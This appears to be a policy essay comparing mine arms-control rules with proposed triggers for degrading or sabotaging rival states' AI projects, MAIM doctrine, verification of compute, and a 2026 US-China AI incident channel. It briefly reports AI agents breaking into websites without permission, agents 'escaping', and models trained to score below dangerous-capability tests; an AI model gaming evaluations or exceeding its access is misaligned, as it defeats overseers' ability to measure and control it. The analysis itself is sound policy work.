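During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they sank neutral ships even after the fighting had ended. The governments that met at The Hague in 1907 didn't think they could ban sea mines, so they tried to make them less dangerous to peaceful shipping. Article 1 of *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) has three rules:

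1. A contact mine without an anchor must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it.
2. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
3. A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. To meet the second rule, an engineer could use a spring that the taut cable holds back. If the cable breaks, the spring disconnects the detonator. The first rule is slightly less clear, because a captain who stayed near his mines might claim he still controlled them. An engineer can avoid that argument by starting the clock when the mine enters the water, which satisfies the rule under either reading.

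Article 2 instead depends on a government's purpose in laying the mines. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A government could get round this by claiming that it also hoped to sink a warship, and inspecting the mine's mechanism could not disprove that claim.

The convention had other weaknesses. States whose mines didn't meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules also applied only if every country in the war had joined, so a single non-member's involvement released the rest from them. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, though it has influenced the customary law that binds states even without a treaty.

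The wording of the 1907 rules for contact mines is also out of date. Iran reportedly laid at least a dozen mines in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. *Iran's Hormuz trap* (Hilotin, 2026) describes one of the two types as a moored mine with magnetic and acoustic sensors. Such a mine can detect a ship without touching it, so the 1907 rules don't cover it. A trigger that named a particular kind of AI hardware would probably go out of date much faster.

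### Ten working mines in 10,000

Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of small landmines over a wide area in minutes, and nobody can map them precisely. In 1996 governments responded by amending part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons thought to be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The amended text, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), is usually called Amended Protocol II. It entered into force in December 1998 and had 106 parties in July 2025, according to the United Nations.

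Under the Protocol, every anti-personnel mine that an army delivers from a distance needs two mechanisms. One makes the mine destroy itself. The other is a back-up that disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With both mechanisms combined, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

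Suppose an aircraft drops 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. At least 9,000 must destroy themselves within 30 days, which leaves up to 1,000 on the ground. After 120 days, at most 10 may still work. If 1,000 mines are left at day 30, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, a failure rate of no more than 1%. The back-up could be less reliable if the self-destruct mechanism worked better. If only 100 mines were left at day 30, the back-up could fail in 10 of them and the field would still meet the standard.

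The Protocol doesn't limit how many of the 1,000 leftover mines can stay active between day 30 and day 120, so in principle all of them could remain dangerous until shortly before day 120.

Like paired warning sensors, the two mechanisms also need to fail for different reasons. A single defect could stop the timer from starting and also keep the battery alive, because the timer would draw no current. If 1 mine in 500 had this defect, 20 out of 10,000 would still work after 120 days, twice the limit, even if all the others disabled themselves on time.

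The US Defense Department claims much better results than the Protocol demands. According to the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, it puts the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent and that of deactivation within 120 days at 99.999 per cent. If the second figure covers both mechanisms together, the results for 10,000 mines would be:

| | Mines that fail to self-destruct | Mines still working after 120 days |
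|---|---|---|
| Protocol's limits | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10 |
| American claims | About 1 | About 0.1, or one mine in every ten such fields |

### Why governments could accept these triggers

A timer measures elapsed time, and the spring in a sea mine responds to a slack cable. Neither depends on who started the war or why. The mine becomes harmless whether its owner is the aggressor or the victim, so the owner doesn't have to accept an accusation of wrongdoing. In this respect the mines resemble a geofenced weapon.

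An enemy can make a moored sea mine disable itself by cutting its cable, but this gains the enemy little. Minesweepers already cut these cables routinely so that the mines float to the surface, where the crew can destroy them. The 1907 rule makes this work safer, but the enemy still has to find and cut each cable, and the owner loses only a mine that it would have lost without the rule. To make a landmine's timer disable it early, the enemy would have to tamper with the mine itself. By contrast, one forged first-strike signal could shut down all of A's military data centres at once.

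The owner also loses little when its mines disable themselves, and sometimes even welcomes it. An army that scatters mines to delay an enemy for a week may want to advance over the same ground a month later.

Because an early failure matters so little, engineers can design a mine so that most faults make it harmless. The battery back-up works this way, since a mine that needs power can't explode without it. B would like A's switch to work the same way and shut down the data centres whenever the switch itself broke. But A would then risk losing its military AI because of a worn-out part.

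### Proving that the timers work

Suppose B wants 95 per cent confidence that A's mines meet the Protocol's limits. To confirm that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, B could watch 29 mines in a row do so on time. To confirm that no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days, it would need 2,995 mines in a row without a failure. A claim of 1 in 100,000, like the American one, would take about 300,000. (If the true failure rate were right at the limit, a perfect run this long would happen less than about 5 per cent of the time.)

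Such tests would be expensive but possible, unlike a test on a real first strike. State A could activate thousands of mines at once on a firing range, with no war and nobody nearby. The results might still overstate how reliably the mines disable themselves, since mines stored for fifteen years may not work as well as new ones.

The Protocol doesn't provide for inspections or give B any right to watch. Its members only have to consult each other and submit annual reports, which may cover the technical requirements. Critics complained in 1996 that the permitted 10 per cent failure rate was too high and that nobody could verify compliance, according to an article archived by the Global Policy Forum.

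Timothy Connolly, a former senior Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines where their own troops were operating, because they didn't trust the self-destruct timers. This is second-hand testimony, and Human Rights Watch campaigns against mines, but the officers had good reason to want the timers to work. Their reported distrust suggests that an official reliability figure may not convince even the soldiers who have to walk through the minefield.

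### Exceptions and wartime use

The Protocol still allows an army to lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand if it fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving. If an enemy attack drives the army out, the Protocol excuses it from these duties until it regains control. The mines then stay dangerous after the people responsible for the fence have gone, which is when a timer would be most useful.

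States could also announce on joining that they would postpone the self-destruct rules for older mines for up to nine years from the Protocol's entry into force, until December 2007 at the latest. A declaration on the Dutch government's treaty database shows that Belarus invoked this clause in 2004. States that postponed still had to give their remotely delivered anti-personnel mines at least one of the two mechanisms.

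The Protocol sets no numerical limits for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. They must have a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The back-up should stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. Compliance is therefore a matter of judgement. If a farmer drove over such a mine and set it off six months after it was laid, the army responsible could say that a better timer hadn't been feasible or that the mine still had a military purpose.

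These looser rules would cover the mines that the United States appears to have dropped near Shiraz, Iran, in March 2026. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that experts identified them from photographs as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. Iranian state television said several people had died. The US military declined to comment, and CBS couldn't independently verify the images.

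The BLU-91/B has three settings for its self-destruct delay, according to OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions. Photographs can identify the mine, but they can't show whether its timer will work. Even if the timer works, the mine endangers anyone nearby because it may explode without warning hours or days after it lands. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain the reported use of the mines in Iran and current American policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth had signed a memo that left limits on landmines to case-by-case decisions.

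### Why many governments banned the mines anyway

In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) describe "widespread dismay" when the 1996 negotiations ended without stronger measures. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa. At the final drafting conference in September 1997, the United States asked for several exceptions. Kanwal notes in *Ban on anti-personnel landmines* that one was for self-destructing mines. Another was for anti-tank systems that contain anti-personnel mines. The conference rejected the requests. In December, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers, but the United States did not sign.

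Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) argues against an exception. It accepts that a mine that soon destroys itself should be less dangerous than one that lasts for decades. But armies scatter self-destructing mines at random and in large numbers, which could make them worse for civilians in some ways. Clearing them would be less dangerous but just as slow and expensive, because deminers can't tell from outside whether a mine has deactivated. In the field of 10,000 mines, they might have to treat all 1,000 leftover mines as live, although only ten are.

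In *it doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, a discussion on a deminers' mailing list, Robin (2020) replies that every deminer would still prefer mines with timers to mines without them. That seems right for any given minefield, since ten live mines after 120 days are far better than 10,000. The stronger objection to timers is that armies may lay more mines if they think the danger is temporary. If an army laid ten times as many, fewer live mines would remain after 120 days than in an ordinary minefield, but civilians would face ten times as many in the first weeks.

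A complete ban is also easier to check. To prove a breach of the 1996 Protocol, investigators may have to find out when a mine was laid, whether it was inside a fence and how reliable its timer is. Under the Ottawa Convention, they only have to show that a member laid an anti-personnel mine.

But a state that fears attack gives up more under a complete ban than under a rule that mines must disable themselves. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention because they fear Russia. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine tried to suspend the convention during its war with Russia, which the campaigners' annual report calls unlawful. The convention still covers 162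 states, and those that have left must still follow the 1996 Protocol if they are party to it.

### What a first-strike switch could borrow

A timer inside a mine keeps running even if the government that installed it changes its mind. An automatic degradation mechanism would also have to keep working after such a change. But the timer doesn't stop the government from making new mines without timers, and the Protocol has no automatic penalty for doing so. Its members agreed that mines should disable themselves, but left violations to consultations and national courts.

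A and B could apply the Protocol's approach to reliability to the part of the mechanism that cuts the power. They could require that a valid signal fail to shut down a data centre at most once in 1,000 attempts, require a back-up that works differently, and test both. This would reduce the risk of a faulty switch, but it would not settle a dispute over the trigger.

The mines' error rates are also easier to tolerate because there are so many mines. If each of 10,000 mines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to disable itself, and they fail independently, about ten will stay active, and the chance that most of them will is practically zero. A single switch with the same failure rate either works or leaves A with all its military AI. A could put separate switches on a hundred data centres to reduce the effect of one broken switch. But if all hundred relied on the same evidence, one error in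 it would affect them all.

The two states might also copy the timer. A's data centres could shut down every thirty days unless A and B both entered a renewal code. The two would easily agree that thirty days had passed, and if A struck first, B could withhold its code without a machine having to verify the attack. But B could also withhold its code in peacetime to extract concessions, and if A attacked on the second day, it would have four weeks to finish the war before its data centres shut down.

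## AI red lines and the US–China incident channel

Rivals can agree on a date much more easily than they can agree that an AI project has become too dangerous to leave alone, or that an attack by an AI system was an accident. In March 2025 three American authors predicted that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they thought it threatened their survival. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, a far milder measure than sabotage.

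### Sabotage as the penalty for racing ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to disable the AI project of any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have a reason to act whether or not the state can keep control of a vastly superior AI, because it could use the AI to subdue them, and losing control would put everyone in danger.

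The clearest example of a bid for AI dominance is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. Suppose one system can do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the owner would get a decade of progress in a year. A government crash programme to build superintelligence would also alarm rivals. But the paper recommends that rivals spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers.

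Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the penalty in much more detail than the trigger. Their example of an "escalation ladder" starts with spying on developers, then rises through covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run to make the AI worse than expected, to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes and a wider conflict. The trigger is simply that any rival believes an AI project "poses an unacceptable risk". They recognise this difficulty, classing preparation for cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task but defining the thresholds for escalation as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one that no single solution will settle.

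### Is there a line to cross?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out arguments for and against the view that China would sabotage American AI. One argument against is that "there are no clear red lines". A nuclear strike either happens or doesn't, but the United States could add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw a good moment to intervene.

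Recursion is gradual too. AI systems might do a fifth of a laboratory's research one year and half of it the next. If a treaty banned "fully autonomous" research, the laboratory could claim to comply by employing one person to approve every experiment.

Delaney also gives two answers to this objection, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics. One is that an unclear line can still deter. NATO countries haven't spelled out what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. The other is that sabotage can show where the line is. China would begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and the two governments would have time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

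The first answer is persuasive for threats, because China's leaders can keep Washington guessing and decide when the time comes. It doesn't help with an automatic mechanism, whose designers have to write the threshold down in advance.

The second answer conflicts with one of the attractions of covert sabotage, its deniability. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker hide sabotage. If B sabotages a run and A's engineers blame a software bug, A learns nothing about where B's line is. Mistaking a bug for sabotage is worse, because A might retaliate for an attack that never happened. B could avoid both mistakes by admitting when it had sabotaged a run, but it would then lose the deniability that made covert sabotage fairly safe.

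A rival also has to know what the other side is doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a spy could learn this at most AI companies by using a flaw in the iPhone or Slack that its maker hasn't found. Delaney agrees that American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from China. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might have good information and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could also surprise it. And even if a state knew exactly what its rival's AI system could do this month, it wouldn't know what the rival's armed forces will be able to do with it next year. American analysts had a similar problem with the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

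Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The estimates are one person's rough judgements, but they suggest that even someone who finds the logic of MAIM strong shouldn't count on it working.

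### How sabotage differs from a switch

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require state A's agreement. State B chooses the evidence, judges it and carries out the penalty, so the two states don't need to negotiate a trigger. They still disagree about the evidence, but they find this out after B has attacked.

Sabotage punishes A for building a powerful AI, whereas automatic degradation punishes A for attacking someone with it. With sabotage, B can therefore act while A is still vulnerable, and doesn't have to hope that A will still care about a penalty once it is overwhelmingly strong. But B may punish a state that never intended harm.

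Sabotage is also much riskier for B than relying on A's own switch to cut the power, because the switch doesn't require B to attack anyone. Delaney thinks China would have good reason to fear fierce retaliation if it attacked AI infrastructure on American soil, partly because the same infrastructure supports the economy and the armed forces. A false alarm would be bad under either arrangement, but A is more likely to treat it as a technical failure if no foreign missile was involved.

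MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend formal understandings not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. That would make B better informed, but it would also make it easier for B to steal A's AI or plant false evidence, and criminals could use the same weaknesses.

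Hendrycks and his co-authors also mention "joint off-switches", which would let several states disable a project together. This comes closer to automatic degradation, but A and B would again have to agree, this time on who could use the switch and on what evidence.

### What the two sides could measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to estimate from outside. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

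chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

Suppose state A runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that, so the total is about 3 × 10^26 operations. State B could estimate the number of chips from satellite images of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but it would have to guess the percentage. If B thinks it is between 20 and 60 per cent, its estimate of the total ranges from about 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26. If the limit were 3 × 10^26, B wouldn't know whether A had broken it.

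A fixed computing limit would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years. State A could then build the system that worried State B without coming near the limit.

B also can't easily tell from a satellite image what the chips are doing. Much of an intelligence recursion would consist of running thousands of copies of an existing AI, which uses chips much as a popular chatbot does. So the activity that is supposed to be the clearest justification for sabotage may look from outside like the consumer services that rivals are supposed to spare.

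Chips that report their location would help B find the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think adding this feature through a firmware update is a fairly simple technical task, but that it is harder to stop smuggling or verify that a state has really scrapped its old chips. Even if every new chip reported its location, A might have a warehouse of older ones that didn't, and its armed forces would be unlikely to want to reveal where their own chips were.

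To check a training run itself, B needs some access to the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance at sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices don't exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them. The methods that rely on people could probably start sooner because they need little new hardware, but they are a poor fit for an automatic trigger because somebody has to decide whether a whistleblower is telling the truth.

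Aarne and Petrie distinguish two ways to use chips with an added security processor. The chips could provide proof of the work they had run and leave the response to governments. Or they could enforce agreed rules by themselves, with governments changing the rules through cryptographically signed updates. The second approach is much closer to automatic degradation. Both need new chips that manufacturers would have to build and rivals would have to trust, and A's existing chips would keep working without the new ones.

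Model tests measure danger more directly. Inspectors could ask an AI system to break into a copy of a power company's network. A fixed score on such a test would make a clear trigger, but a developer who knew the test could train the system to score below it. The result also depends on how hard the inspectors try, so inspectors from the two states might honestly report different scores for the same system.

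Hendrycks and his co-authors have another objection to pauses that begin when a test finds a dangerous ability. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, so a state that distrusted its rival would carry on in secret. An automatic penalty based on tests would have the same problem, unless B could find systems that A had never submitted for testing.

They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually help, though they call the idea speculative. An AI system inside A's data centre would examine the code and commands, then report only whether A was creating "new destabilizing models". The system could reveal almost nothing else, whereas human inspectors might carry secrets home. But B would have to rely on a verdict without seeing the evidence behind it, as Russia was asked to do in the dispute over its missile. The designers would also have to define "destabilizing" for the system.

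### The channel of September 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the talks would serve US security and expected Washington to learn about China's progress and weak points (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The incident channel came out of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead an AI dialogue and had already held its first session. The ministry said the two sides would also set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents" and hold the next session by the end of November.

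When Trump and Xi met later that week, both governments confirmed these plans in similar terms, differing mainly in what they called the technology. The White House fact sheet of 25 September described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for super intelligence incidents, while China's list of results called the technology artificial intelligence. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the next day only that it took the American wording seriously and respected it, according to *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

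The term "super intelligence" probably makes no difference in a conversation, because the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general, but it could matter a lot in a trigger for an automatic penalty. If a simple program in a Chinese drone mistook an American ship for a target, that would be an AI incident by any ordinary definition, but few people would call the program super intelligent.

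Neither government seems to have published a threshold for using the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to "serious incidents". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

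Bessent thinks each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That leaves a gap for models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, China might not know about the attack and might not regard it as an incident involving its own models.

The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. Public reports don't show whether it took place, and neither side appears to have announced any result. Bessent had expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could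 prevent some incidents, but the two countries would still need to decide which of the remaining ones to report.

### What should count as an incident

The most detailed Chinese description of what the November session might cover is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It lists possible directions, not an agreed agenda. It proposes that the two countries first define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report.

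Experts outside government have proposed alerts for unauthorised access by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), for serious physical or economic harm, and for any effect on nuclear command. Each would rely on different evidence:

| Possible threshold | Who would probably notice first | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gains access without permission | The agent's developer, or the owner of the network | Whether an agent acted alone or a person directed it |
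| Serious physical or economic harm | The country that suffers it | Whether AI caused the harm, and how much is "serious" |
| An effect on nuclear command | The armed forces that operate the system | Whether there was any effect, since they may refuse to show the evidence |

Unauthorised access is the broadest of the three. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If every such case required an alert, officials could receive so many calls that they stopped paying attention. But under a rule that required serious harm, the first call might come after a city had lost its electricity. The governments could set a threshold, such as a $1 billion loss, but they would then have to calculate the loss during the crisis.

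The nuclear threshold covers the most dangerous cases and should produce very few calls, but it is also the hardest to use honestly. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese command network, China might not want to confirm that the network was vulnerable, and the United States might not know what its agent had reached.

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether "incident" would also include a stolen model or a market crash. Reporting a stolen model would be awkward, because the government receiving the report might be the thief.

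### Two meanings of "human control"

Two states may agree on a definition and still disagree about what it means in practice. Researchers at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who have worked together on AI and national security, worry that the United States and China can both accept a phrase such as "meaningful human control" while their armed forces follow different practices.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent reported an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the ministry said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole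 operation or would have to confirm every strike.

Suppose an American commander approves each target, while a Chinese commander approves a list of fifty and lets software choose when to attack each one. Both could say a person was in control. If one of those fifty strikes hit a hospital ship after the target had moved, the United States might call it an AI incident, while China might call it a human decision that went wrong.

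TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments would also have to decide which operations are major enough for the rule to apply. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's November 2024 understanding with Joe Biden was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. That makes it easier to understand but no easier to verify, since a rival can't see who is making the decisions inside a nuclear command centre.

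### Is a hotline any use without a list?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. He argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone call could help even if no treaty defined the event. An official could describe what the agents were doing, and engineers could help stop them.

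A mistaken call also does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. If B's officials call about an intrusion that turns out to be harmless, both sides lose an hour, but if the same intrusion triggers a penalty that shuts down A's data centres, A may lose the ability to defend itself. So a threshold too vague for a penalty may be good enough for a call.

States can also build habits of communication before they agree on precise rules. The US and Chinese militaries meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and review how well each has followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping argues that they need to keep refining those rules. Officials could handle AI incidents the same way, writing a list after discussing a few dozen real cases.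 Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without reports there are no cases to learn from.

But according to the same commentary, if the two countries can't agree on what a major risk is, they can't coordinate their response. A government that wants to avoid embarrassment can decide that an incident wasn't serious and keep quiet. The other government then can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or the first government is hiding something. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. He wants governments to develop these scenarios before a disaster forces them to.

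A hotline may also help a state that lies. State A could attack state B's power grid, then call to say that its AI agents had escaped and its engineers were working on the problem. A would gain time for as long as B believed this. A list of reportable incidents wouldn't prevent the lie, but it could require A to hand over specific records with the call, such as the agents' instructions and activity logs, which A would then have to forge as well.

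Starting with a channel seems the stronger option, mainly because the two governments are so far from agreeing on anything more ambitious. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump told Fox News during the Shenzhen visit that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But he has also said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A channel lets officials deal with accidents in the meantime, but it offers very little reassurance to a country that fears a deliberate attack, since the attacker would either not call or lie.

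If the United States and China ever attached a penalty, failure to report an incident might be a better trigger than the incident itself. Suppose each had to report within 24 hours of learning that one of its AI agents had entered a foreign power grid. If country B found an AI agent in its grid on Monday and country A had said nothing by Wednesday, B wouldn't have to prove that A meant to attack. B would still have to show that the agent was A's and that A knew about the intrusion. The 24 hours couldn't fairly start at the intrusion, because a company might take days to discover what its agents had done. And if war began within those 24 hours, a government would have no reason to care about the deadline.
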